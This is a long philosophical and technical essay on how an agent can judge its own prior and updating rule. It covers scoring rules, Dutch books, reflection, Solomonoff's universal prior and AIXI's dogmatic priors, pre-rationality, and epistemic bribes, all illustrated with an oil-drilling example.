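Credences leave more room for correction, because someone who is unsure of a claim can't already regard his credence as perfectly accurate. But Gibbard doubted that caring about truth could explain why the score should be proper. The distance score also rewards higher credences in truths and lower ones in falsehoods, yet under it an agent with a credence of 0.3 expects to do better by moving to 0. Gibbard looked for the explanation in how credences guide action, and Levinstein's result helps with that explanation.

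James Joyce has a different argument for strict propriety. He claims that for every probability assignment, there is some body of evidence to which it is the only rational response. For instance, the agent might learn that the objective chance of oil is exactly 0.3. If a score made another credence look at least as good by the agent's own calculation, the agent could rationally move to it, and 0.3 would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Even if it works, it assumes that a rational credence must rank itself first, so it can't give an agent independent evidence that its own credence is good.

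Some reasons to care about accuracy also favor scores that aren't proper. The encyclopedia describes an objection by Levinstein that a claim can matter more in some states of the world than in others. Suppose accuracy about oil is three times as important to the prospector if the oil is there. With a credence of 0.3, he minimizes his expected penalty by moving to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. Judged by his present beliefs, the new credence is better, even though nothing suggests that oil is more likely. He doesn't need this change to make practical choices, because he can use the original 0.3 with utilities that already reflect how much each outcome matters.

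### Bad priors that endorse themselves

The theorems hold for every prior, including bad ones. For example, three agents might all conditionalize on the 80 percent test. The first starts with a credence of 0.01 in oil, and even a positive result raises it only to 0.04, so it never drills. The second starts at 0.3 and drills after a positive result. The third starts at 0.9 and always drills.

| Evaluating credence in oil | Scheme starting at 0.01 | Scheme starting at 0.3 | Scheme starting at 0.9 |
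|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | −1.11 | −5.84 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.56 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7.08 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 (the outsider's) | 0 | 3.4 | 2 |

Each of the three agents ranks its own scheme first. The outsider, who knows that oil is found half the time, ranks the scheme starting at 0.01 last. The agent using that scheme will not discover this by calculating, because it thinks the other two are wasting money, even though it follows Bayes's rule perfectly.

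Evidence can reduce the disagreement. Without the test, the outsider ranked the agent that starts at 0.9 above the one that starts at 0.3. With it, the order is reversed, because the less confident agent acts on the result. Anyone with a starting credence between about 0.13 and 0.71 would adopt the same policy, so with a good test the choice of prior often makes no practical difference. The agent that starts at 0.01 needs more evidence, but three independent positive results in a row would raise its credence to about 0.39, just enough to make it drill.

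More evidence can't help an agent that has ruled out the truth. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, gives the example of an agent that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one third of the time or that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Heads and tails keep overtaking each other in the count, so the agent keeps switching between the hypotheses and never settles on one.

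If the agent starts with even credences, it first predicts heads with a probability of 0.5, for a quadratic penalty of 0.25. It expects conditionalization to reveal the true bias and lower its average penalty to 0.222. But the coin is fair, so the agent's average penalty rises to about 0.278 whenever it becomes nearly certain of either bias. It would do better to keep predicting 0.5 without updating. It can't discover this by scoring its scheme with its own beliefs, because it gives zero probability to the coin's being fair.

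Arguments that avoid evaluating beliefs don't rule out bad priors either. According to the encyclopedia, Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew (2020) scored an agent's prior and its updating plan together. If the plan departs from conditionalization, some other prior and plan have a better total score in every possible state of the world. But no alternative scores better in every state than a prior paired with a plan to conditionalize on it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out any of the agents that start at 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9.

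In 1931, more than three decades before Good, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave two arguments about the value of evidence. As Torsell explains, she considered a person making a series of bets. Her first argument shows that more information never lowers the person's actual gains, provided that the person's probabilities match the real frequencies. The second doesn't need this condition, but it shows only that the person's expected gains, calculated with those probabilities, won't be lower. An agent judging itself can use the second argument with any prior, but to use the first, it needs some reason to think that its probabilities match the frequencies.

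None of this requires the agent to think that it knows more than anyone else. Suppose a geologist started with the same credence of 0.3 but has already seen the test result. By the agent's present beliefs, adopting her new credence, whatever it is, is worth 1.56, compared with 0 for keeping its own. The theorems only compare schemes that use the same evidence, and the geologist has more. Similarly, an agent can expect, by its present beliefs, to do better by replacing its guess with the result of a long calculation, even though it doesn't yet know what that result will be.

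### Can the agent count on its later reasoning?

Good's proof assumes that the agent will use the evidence properly. A prospector might doubt this about himself. Suppose he thinks he may misread the printout and drill only after a negative result. If q is his probability of reading it correctly, the test is worth

1.56q − 2.76(1 − q) = 4.32q − 2.76

which is positive only if q is above about 0.64. A prospector with less confidence in himself should turn down the free test and leave. By his present beliefs, conditionalization is still the best rule to follow, but he doesn't expect to follow it.

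A well-known argument for conditionalization tries to show that a plan to update any other way is irrational in itself. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. David Lewis devised one for updating rules. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.3 plans to move to 0.5 after a positive test, instead of the 0.63 that Bayes's rule gives. A bookmaker who knows the plan proceeds as follows.

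1. Before the test, he sells the agent a ticket that pays 100 if there is oil, with a full refund if the test is negative. Its fair price is 100 times the agent's conditional credence in oil, or 63.16.
2. He also sells it a ticket that pays 13.16 if the test is positive. The agent gives this a probability of 0.38, so it pays 5.
3. If the test is positive, he buys back the first ticket for 50, which the agent now considers a fair price.

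After a positive result, the agent loses 13.16 on the first ticket and wins 13.16 on the second, for which it paid 5. After a negative result, it gets its money back on the first ticket and loses the 5 it paid for the second. Either way it loses 5, and it could have worked this out before buying anything. If it planned a credence above 0.63, the bookmaker could reverse the bets.

Demski objects that the bookmaker must know how the agent will update. The bookmaker has to decide before the test whether to sell or buy the first ticket, and the right choice depends on whether the agent's later credence will be too low or too high. A Dutch book shows irrationality only if the bookmaker has no information that the agent lacks, because anyone can make money from an agent by knowing something it doesn't, such as whether there is oil.

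The objection has no force against an agent that has settled on a rule and knows it. Such an agent can predict its later credence as well as the bookmaker can, so it has no excuse for accepting the bets. But suppose the agent will think about the geology overnight after a positive result. It can't predict its later credence, and it gives a 56 percent chance to 0.5 and a 44 percent chance to 0.8, which average about 0.63. A bookmaker who knows no more than this can't guarantee a profit, even though neither later credence is the one that conditionalizing on the test would give.

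Demski takes up a view that Jeffrey called radical probabilism, which requires an agent's credences to be coherent at each time but does not require every change to come from conditionalizing on something learned with certainty. Part of the appeal is that real agents also change their minds by thinking. A person may learn a lot from a long calculation without observing anything new about the world. A defender of strict conditionalization can reply that the agent should conditionalize on having had a certain experience or received a certain message, much as Schoenfield recommends. This keeps the rule, but the agent's prior then has to cover every way its senses, memory and calculations might go wrong.

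Without a fixed rule, something else has to connect the agent's present beliefs with its later ones. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle says that an agent's present credence in a claim, conditional on its later credence being r, should be r. It follows that the present credence must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The conditionalizer in the drilling problem meets this requirement, since 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 equals 0.3 after rounding. The halfway rule also produces the right average, but it violates the principle. An agent following it will have a credence of 0.47 in oil only after a positive result, and its present credence in oil given a positive result is 0.63.

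In 1999 van Fraassen gave a weaker version of reflection, which requires only that the agent's prior be a weighted average of the sets of credences it might have later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this version can require conditionalization. Suppose each possible later set of credences assigns probability 1 to exactly one member of a partition, and no two assign it to the same member. Each set must then be what the agent would get by conditionalizing its prior on that member. The agent that thinks overnight doesn't meet this condition, because it might end up with either of two credences after the same test result. It can satisfy reflection without following a rule it could write down in advance.

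Reflection also goes wrong for an agent that expects its judgment to deteriorate. Suppose the prospector knows that after four drinks he will have a credence of 0.9 in oil, whatever the rock is like. Under reflection, he should have that credence now, while he is sober. Demski proposes applying the principle only to changes that come from a sound way of thinking, so that the prospector can trust his conclusions after a night of study but not after a night in the bar. But the prospector has to use his present beliefs to decide which ways of thinking are sound. If he believes that feeling lucky is a sign of oil, he can satisfy reflection while raising his credence every time he feels lucky.

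## Can a universal prior or a prior over priors act as a neutral judge?

An agent that uses its own beliefs to compare ways of forming beliefs tends to rank its own way first, so it might look for other beliefs to judge by, ones that don't favor any way in advance. The best-developed candidate is the universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could simulate. An agent using it could not have made the earlier mistake of ruling out a fair coin, because a very short program can describe one.

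### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in 1964. It relies on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable translation program. If someone chooses the machine's input bits by tossing a fair coin, a particular n-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−n). The universal prior assigns each sequence of data the total probability of the programs that output it.

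A universal prior gives simple patterns a high probability because short programs can produce them. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern is the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) connects this prior to Occam's razor and to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence.

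AIXI is the agent that acts on this prior. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called the theory "parameter-free" and argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". If that were right, an agent could use AIXI's prior as its evaluating beliefs without having to defend its own choice of prior.

### AIXI's decision formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. If it lives for m steps, it chooses

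a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_t + … + r_m] Σ_{p: U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−|p|)

U is the universal machine, and each program p for it represents one way the environment might work. The rightmost sum covers every program that would respond to the actions a_1 to a_m with exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m. Each program contributes 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. This sum is the prior, the only place where AIXI's beliefs enter the formula.

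The square bracket contains the total reward from now on. Each Σ over percepts sums over the possible responses to an action, and each max picks the best action given the earlier responses. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan. The percepts e_1 to e_m include past ones, so the formula excludes any program that would have produced a different past, which has the same effect as conditionalizing. The formula doesn't divide by the probability of the past, but that probability is the same for every action, so dividing by it wouldn't change their ranking.

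This is the calculation in Good's theorem with a different choice of prior. In the drilling problem with a free test, the program weights might happen to match a credence of 0.3. The last sum would then give the probabilities, such as 0.24 for a positive result followed by oil, and the best plan would still be worth 1.56.

The position of the prior matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a version with the sum over environments before the later maximizations. Taken literally, this lets each later action be the best one for the particular environment, as if the agent were about to find out which environment it is in. A prospector with a credence of 0.3 and no test would value waiting a day and then deciding at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Waiting is worth 0, because he will know no more the next day. With the prior inside the maximizations, each action has to be a compromise between all the environments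 that fit the history so far.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents may do better in particular environments. In the earlier notation, AIXI maximizes V_P(s), where P is its own prior. The credence of 0.3 also ranked first when expected utility was calculated with that same credence, so this kind of optimality can't show that the universal prior is a good one.

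### Why prediction tolerates a poor choice of machine

The formula also has a free parameter, the machine U. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, just as a task that takes one built-in command in one programming language may take a page of code in another.

If the agent only has to predict, this matters less than one might fear. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard result. For any two universal machines U and V, there are positive constants c and C such that

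c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x)

for every sequence x, where M_U and M_V are the universal priors on the two machines. The constants depend on the length of the programs that translate between the machines, but not on the length of x.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives a limit on how much worse the universal prior can do than any rival predictor on the same data. Suppose a forecaster loses −log₂ q bits when an event it gave probability q happens, so a forecast at even odds always loses one bit. If an n-bit program lets the universal machine imitate the rival, the universal prior's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most n bits, however long the sequence is.

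For example, suppose that every third well along a ridge strikes oil, and that this pattern takes 12 bits to express on one machine and 40 on another. Over a thousand wells, a forecaster guessing at even odds loses 1,000 bits, while one using a universal prior loses at most 12 bits with the first machine or 40 with the second, so the choice of machine hardly matters. Over 20 wells, however, the guesser loses only 20 bits, so the 40-bit limit doesn't guarantee that the second machine's prior will do better than guessing. Even in prediction, a short-lived agent depends on having a machine that suits its world.

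An agent that only predicts can correct a bad prior because it sees the next item in the sequence whatever it predicted. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior keeps it from drilling, it never sees the result that would have corrected that prior.

### A prior that enforces any policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct, for any computable policy, however foolish, a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, because it is a weighted average of the policy's future rewards.

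Let π be the policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture, meaning an average of all computable environments weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν switches to a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. ξ′ is still a universal mixture because it contains ξ and therefore gives every computable environment some weight.

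ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything the agent sees while it follows π. Its evidence therefore never favors one over the other, so the probability it assigns to ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and the probability it assigns to ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε). Following π is worth the same in both. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating, which is less than ε. The agent will therefore stick to π as long as it expects π to bring a future reward above ε.

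Suppose ε is 0.1 and π is the policy of staying in the office and never drilling, which brings a steady reward of 0.2. The agent has a credence of about 0.91 that drilling will ruin it forever. Even if ξ gives drilling a value close to 1, the agent values it at no more than about 0.09, so it stays in the office. The prospector who started with a credence of 0.01 in oil could change his mind after three positive tests, but this agent could change its mind only by drilling, which it considers too dangerous to try.

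Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In their example, the task is to predict bits for reward, and the policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy and does worse than random guessing, which would get half the bits right. The threat of hell fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because hell then takes away almost nothing the agent values.

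A prior can also make an agent that lives for m steps indifferent between all policies. Leike and Hutter construct such a prior from a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before passing them to the environment. Under this prior, the agent's actions don't affect what it sees, so all policies have the same expected utility and its behavior depends on how it breaks ties.

AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, even with a dogmatic prior. Similarly, the prospector in the office learns to predict office life very well. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that an agent's prior is good for making decisions, since they may not cover the actions the prior has led it to avoid.

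### Scoring agents with a universal prior

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments. With w_ν as the weight of environment ν and V_ν^π as the value of policy π in it, the score is

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν V_ν^π

This measure scores any policy, whatever beliefs produced it, which is what the agent wanted from a neutral judge. But its weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same machine.

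If AIXI's prior and the intelligence measure use different universal machines, AIXI can come close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter first prove this by giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for a policy that scores very badly. They then keep AIXI fixed and change the measure by adding an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable universal prior, a policy of doing nothing also scores within any chosen margin of the maximum. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

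Pareto optimality, a form of dominance, doesn't depend on the prior's weights, but it can't be used to choose between policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy does.

Their proof uses "buddy environments". Suppose policy B is at least as good as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can write a program that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any two policies that differ, because the set of all computable environments includes one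 that rewards each possible action in this way.

### Looking for a natural machine

A defender of the universal prior can reply that nobody would choose these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural and think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. Their results show that being universal isn't enough to make a prior good, but they don't show that a typical machine is bad. However, it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without already having a view about which environments are likely.

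One proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can exchange programs with it using short translations. This doesn't exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs at most about 4 extra bits to run the reference machine when ε is 0.1. The length of the translation in the other direction depends mostly on how complicated the enforced policy is, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Even a stricter limit would leave the choice of reference machine open.

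In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He used the lengths of translation programs to set the probabilities of moving from one machine to another. He then looked for a stable distribution that would result from moving between machines indefinitely, but no such distribution exists.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone should agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for people to settle on it. They could still write programs in their favorite languages and run them with an interpreter. A shared machine would keep the constants in theorems about prediction small and make results comparable. The convention is sensible, but agreement on a machine is not evidence about which actions lead to ruin.

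Researchers in algorithmic information theory usually trust only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. This standard would leave an acting agent with very few conclusions, because whatever action a computable policy recommends at the start is the only best one under some universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops versions of AIXI that model themselves, repeats the warning about dogmatic priors, so the problem doesn't come only from treating the agent as separate from its environment.

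More exploration could reduce the agent's dependence on its prior. In environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future eventually learns to act optimally. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that adds extra exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero, whichever machine it uses. But "best achievable" means achievable from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If drilling really would ruin the prospector, he would be wrong to drill to find out. Whether exploring is worth the risk depends on the probability of ruin, which again depends on the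 prior.

### Priors over priors

An agent that can't decide between priors might spread its confidence over several of them. Suppose it gives equal weight to a credence of 0.3 in oil and a credence of 0.9. Its probability of oil is then

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6

Drilling is worth −1.2 by the first credence and 8.4 by the second, for an average of 3.6. An agent with a single credence of 0.6 also values drilling at 16 × 0.6 − 6 = 3.6. The two agents make the same choice in every bet on oil.

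They also agree after new evidence. After a positive result from the 80 percent test, the first prior's credence rises to 0.63 and the second's to 0.97. The second prior gave a positive result a higher probability, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The new weighted average is 0.86, and conditionalizing a credence of 0.6 on the result gives the same number.

A prior over priors can still be useful for building a prior. Suppose 0.3 and 0.9 are two hypotheses about how often wells in a region strike oil, and the agent gives them equal weight. Its probability that the first well strikes oil is then 0.6. Its probability for the second well is 0.75 if the first strikes oil and 0.375 if the first is dry. An agent that treated each well as a separate event with a probability of 0.6 would not learn from the first well. But the mixture is itself a single prior, over sequences of wells instead of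 single wells, and an agent that uses it has no independent way to judge it.

The choice of weights matters as much as the choice of a prior. With a weight of 0.9 on the credence of 0.3 and 0.1 on the credence of 0.9, the average is 0.36, and the agent leaves. The agent could put a further prior over the possible weights, but averaging again would produce another single number.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't narrow the choice of universal prior. Young proves that if a "hyperprior" gives positive weight to every universal machine, the resulting mixture is itself an ordinary universal prior on some machine. He also proves the converse, that every universal prior is the mixture given by some hyperprior of this kind. An eccentric set of weights can therefore produce an eccentric universal prior.

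### Beliefs about where a prior came from

The economist Robin Hanson tried to constrain priors by asking how the agent came to have them. If you learned that an experimenter had adjusted your brain to make you believe that fleas sing, you would probably want to drop the belief. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) gives this idea a mathematical form.

An ordinary Bayesian model can't express beliefs about where priors came from because it assumes that every agent already knows all the priors. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage, at which a "pre-agent" doesn't yet know which priors nature will give to whom. Its probabilities, called a pre-prior, cover both ordinary events and the assignment of priors. Write q_i for agent i's pre-prior and p_1 to p_N for the priors of the N agents. The pre-rationality condition is that, for every ordinary event E,

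q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

In other words, the agent's prior should be what its pre-agent would believe on learning who got which prior.

Suppose a prospector knows that he was equally likely to be born with a credence of 0.3 or 0.9 that there is oil under his land. To be pre-rational, he must assign oil a probability of 0.3 conditional on having been born with the first credence, and 0.9 conditional on the second. This implies that he had a 75 percent chance of getting the higher credence if there is oil and a 12.5 percent chance if there isn't, so he must believe that oil made the higher credence six times as likely. If a gene determines his credence by chance, he has no reason to believe this, and his prior is not pre-rational.

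The condition also restricts what the agent can think about other people. Hanson shows that once the pre-agent knows the agent's prior, it must treat everyone else's priors as irrelevant to ordinary events. For example, suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior is correlated with the size of the universe, and that the other's is correlated with it only insofar as it resembles his. They can't both believe this if they agree that nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior. Agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

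This is a serious objection to some differences between priors. But the condition doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If every prospector has a credence of 0.01 in oil and their pre-priors agree, they all satisfy the condition. The pre-prior is also a set of beliefs that someone has to choose, and Hanson doesn't require different agents to have the same pre-prior.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, raised a further problem with the example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide what a robot will believe about other coins. Depending on the result, the robot believes they land heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Suppose the robot gets two thirds and later learns about the toss. It has no reason to think the toss affected other coins, so conditionalizing on how it was made leaves its credence at two thirds. The robot follows the laws of probability and maximizes expected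 utility, but it isn't pre-rational and can't work out from its beliefs how to become so.

Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but calls Dai's complaint wise. Hanson replied that it is too hard to find, all at once, a procedure for becoming fully rational from any starting point, and that he had only proposed one more constraint. Demski answered that Dai's robot already satisfies the usual Bayesian requirements, so it isn't just any starting point. He compares the situation with game theory, where defining an equilibrium doesn't explain how players could reach it.

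A designer can solve some cases in advance. In Demski's example, cosmic rays occasionally change a robot's beliefs, and the robot uses its original probabilities to undo a change when it finds evidence of one. Dai's robot can't repair itself this way because it has no earlier prior to return to. Hanson's argument seems to imply that people with inherited differences in optimism should move toward the average of the species, but as one commenter objected, an agent may have no reason to think that the average is more accurate than its own prior.

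### Trading probability for utility

There is another difficulty with looking for a neutral prior, which is that an agent's choices don't reveal its prior unless one also knows its utilities. Expected utility is a sum of products p(ω)u(a, ω), so one can replace the probability p with any other probability q, as long as q is positive wherever p is, and replace each utility with

u′(a, ω) = p(ω)u(a, ω)/q(ω)

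Every product stays the same, and so does every choice.

For example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in oil gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 from the possibility of oil and 0.7 × (−6) = −4.2 from the possibility of a dry hole. Another agent has a credence of 0.9 but values striking oil at only 3.33 and a dry hole at −42, so it gets the same two numbers. Both therefore value drilling at −1.2 and decide not to drill. They still agree after a test, because both multiply these numbers by the same probabilities of the observed result given oil and given a dry hole. Each would drill after a positive result and expects to gain 1.56 from the free test.

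Hanson discusses this in a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. If we are free enough to change agents' utilities, we can always describe them as having the same prior, or just as easily as having different ones. He thinks the distinction between probability and utility is still meaningful, since calling an event unlikely isn't the same as calling its consequences unimportant. This is plausible for the drilling problem, where the prospector can check the cost of a dry hole against his accounts. It is less clear for possibilities that nobody will ever observe, where even the agent may find it hard to tell a low probability from a low concern.

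The exchange is also a problem for pre-rationality. Demski finds it reasonable for two people who discover that they differ only by genetic chance to average their beliefs, but not their values. Suppose a brother and sister make different choices about drilling for oil because of such a difference. We might describe the sister as more optimistic about finding oil, or as minding dry holes less. She should reconsider under the first description but not the second. A neutral judge of priors therefore needs some independent way to establish what the agent values.

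### Rules that use no probabilities

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that someone choosing a prior has no probabilities to choose it with, so the rule for choosing it must not require any. Decision theorists have several such rules.

Under maximin, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. In the plain drilling problem, the worst outcome of drilling is −6 and the worst outcome of leaving is 0, so the agent leaves. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an outcome and the best the agent could have got in the same state of the world. The maximum regret is 6 for drilling, if there is no oil, and 10 for leaving, if there is oil, so the agent drills.

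Both rules have familiar weaknesses. Pettigrew objects that maximin is too cautious. It requires choosing an option that pays about 1 whatever happens over one that pays either slightly less than that or 1,000. Minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the prospector could also bet against oil, losing 20 if there is oil and gaining 8 if there isn't. The largest regret is now 14 for drilling, 10 for leaving and 30 for the bet. Adding the bet means he should leave instead of drilling, even though the bet itself ranks last.

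Neither maximin nor minimax regret can rank AIXI's policies over all computable environments. One of those environments always gives a reward of 0, whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case. For every policy, there is also an environment that forever punishes the policy's first action and forever rewards any other first action, so every policy has the same maximum regret of 1.

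The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with weight λ on the best. Drilling then scores 10λ − 6(1 − λ), so the agent drills if λ is above 0.375. The threshold for a credence in oil is the same, but λ isn't a credence, because it applies to each option's best outcome, whichever state of the world produces it. With λ = 0.6, drilling scores 3.6, and so does a bet that pays 10 if there is no oil and loses 6 if there is. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in oil would value that bet at only 0.4.

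Pettigrew generalizes this rule by weighting each outcome, from best to worst, so that the outcomes in between also count. In Raiffa's version of the drilling problem, the outcomes are gains of $200,000 and $50,000 and a loss of $70,000. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give drilling a score of −19,000, while weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give it 8,000. The weights express the agent's attitude to risk, and Pettigrew thinks that many such attitudes are rational.

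He applies the rule to credences instead of practical acts, using their accuracy as the utility. Suppose an agent has to pick a starting credence x in oil and measures accuracy by the quadratic penalty. If x is at least 0.5, the better outcome for accuracy is that there is oil. With a weight of λ on the better outcome, the agent wants to minimize

λ(1 − x)² + (1 − λ)x²

If λ is above 0.5, the minimum is at x = λ and, by symmetry, at x = 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5 or less, the best choice is x = 0.5. An agent that is cautious or neutral about risk must therefore start with a credence of 0.5, while one with λ = 0.7 may start with either 0.7 or 0.3. It will drill if it starts with 0.7 and leave if it starts with 0.3.

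Once the agent has a prior, Pettigrew thinks it should use that prior to choose how to update by maximizing expected accuracy, which leads to conditionalization. The decision rule that doesn't use probabilities applies only to the choice of prior. He accepts that people with the same evidence may rationally end up with very different beliefs, so he isn't offering a way to find one correct prior.

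The rule may also permit priors that are useless for learning. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, considers such an objection, inspired by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Suppose an agent gives the same probability to every possible sequence of oil strikes and dry holes. Even after ten strikes in a row, or a thousand, the agent's credence that the next well will strike oil is still 0.5. Carnap's method with a very large λ has nearly the same fault.

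An agent could instead apply these rules directly to the schemes it is comparing, using practical utility. In the earlier example with three conditionalizers, if the agent treats the test's 80 percent accuracy as known, it can compute each scheme's average gain if there is oil and if there is none.

| Starting credence | Average gain if there is oil | Average gain if there is no oil | Largest regret |
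|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 8 | −1.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −6 | 6 |

Under maximin, the agent picks the scheme that starts at 0.01, which never drills. Under minimax regret, it picks the one that starts at 0.3. Under Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.8 on the better outcome, it picks the one that starts at 0.9. The agent can make each of these choices without a credence in oil, but it needs one to work out which rule will bring it the most utility.

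## What if holding a belief changes what is true?

Most of the comparisons so far assume that the prospector's beliefs don't affect the facts, such as whether there is oil. Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy also assumes that an agent's beliefs don't affect the facts. The assumption fails in the earlier example of the bank that lends only to confident prospectors.

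Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, trace the assumption to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory applies only if the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states of the world. Without this restriction, his theory would lead to absurd choices. Someone deciding whether to turn on the oven might reason that she will either eat well or go hungry, and that in both cases she saves on gas by leaving the oven off. This reasoning fails because whether she eats depends on whether she cooks.

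### A bribe for denying the evidence

*Epistemic Decision Theory*, a 2013 paper by Hilary Greaves, drops the assumption that holding a belief doesn't change what is true, and works through a series of puzzle cases. In the hardest one, Imps, a woman called Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out in a minute. So if she is certain that the child is there, each has an even chance of coming out, and if she is certain that no child is there, all ten come out.

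Emily knows how this works, so she can always match her credence about each summerhouse child to the chance. With the quadratic penalty, a credence that equals the chance p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). Her expected total for the eleven claims is therefore

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

| Credence that the child is there | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Penalty for the first child | Expected penalty for the ten | Total |
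|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total keeps falling as x goes from 1 to 0, so Emily will be most accurate if she denies what she can plainly see. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, because Emily gets ten accurate beliefs in return for one that is completely wrong.

Konek and Levinstein note that taking this bribe increases accuracy only on some measures, but that for any measure there is a similar case in which taking the bribe increases accuracy. For example, suppose accuracy about the child on the grass counts five times as much as accuracy about each of the others. The penalty for denying the evidence is then 5 instead of 1, so Emily should refuse the bribe. But if there are more than twenty children in the summerhouse, she should take it.

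The logarithmic loss, used earlier to compare forecasters, also rules out completely denying that there is a child on the grass, because it gives an infinite penalty to a credence of 0 in a truth. But Emily still does better by doubting that the child is there. If she is certain of it, she loses 10 bits, one for each child in the summerhouse. If her credence is 0.06, she expects to lose only about 6 bits.

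### Causal and evidential expectations

These calculations count the effects of Emily's belief, and decision theorists disagree about how to count the effects of an act. Under evidential decision theory, an agent weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Under causal decision theory, the agent weights outcomes using its beliefs about what the act would cause.

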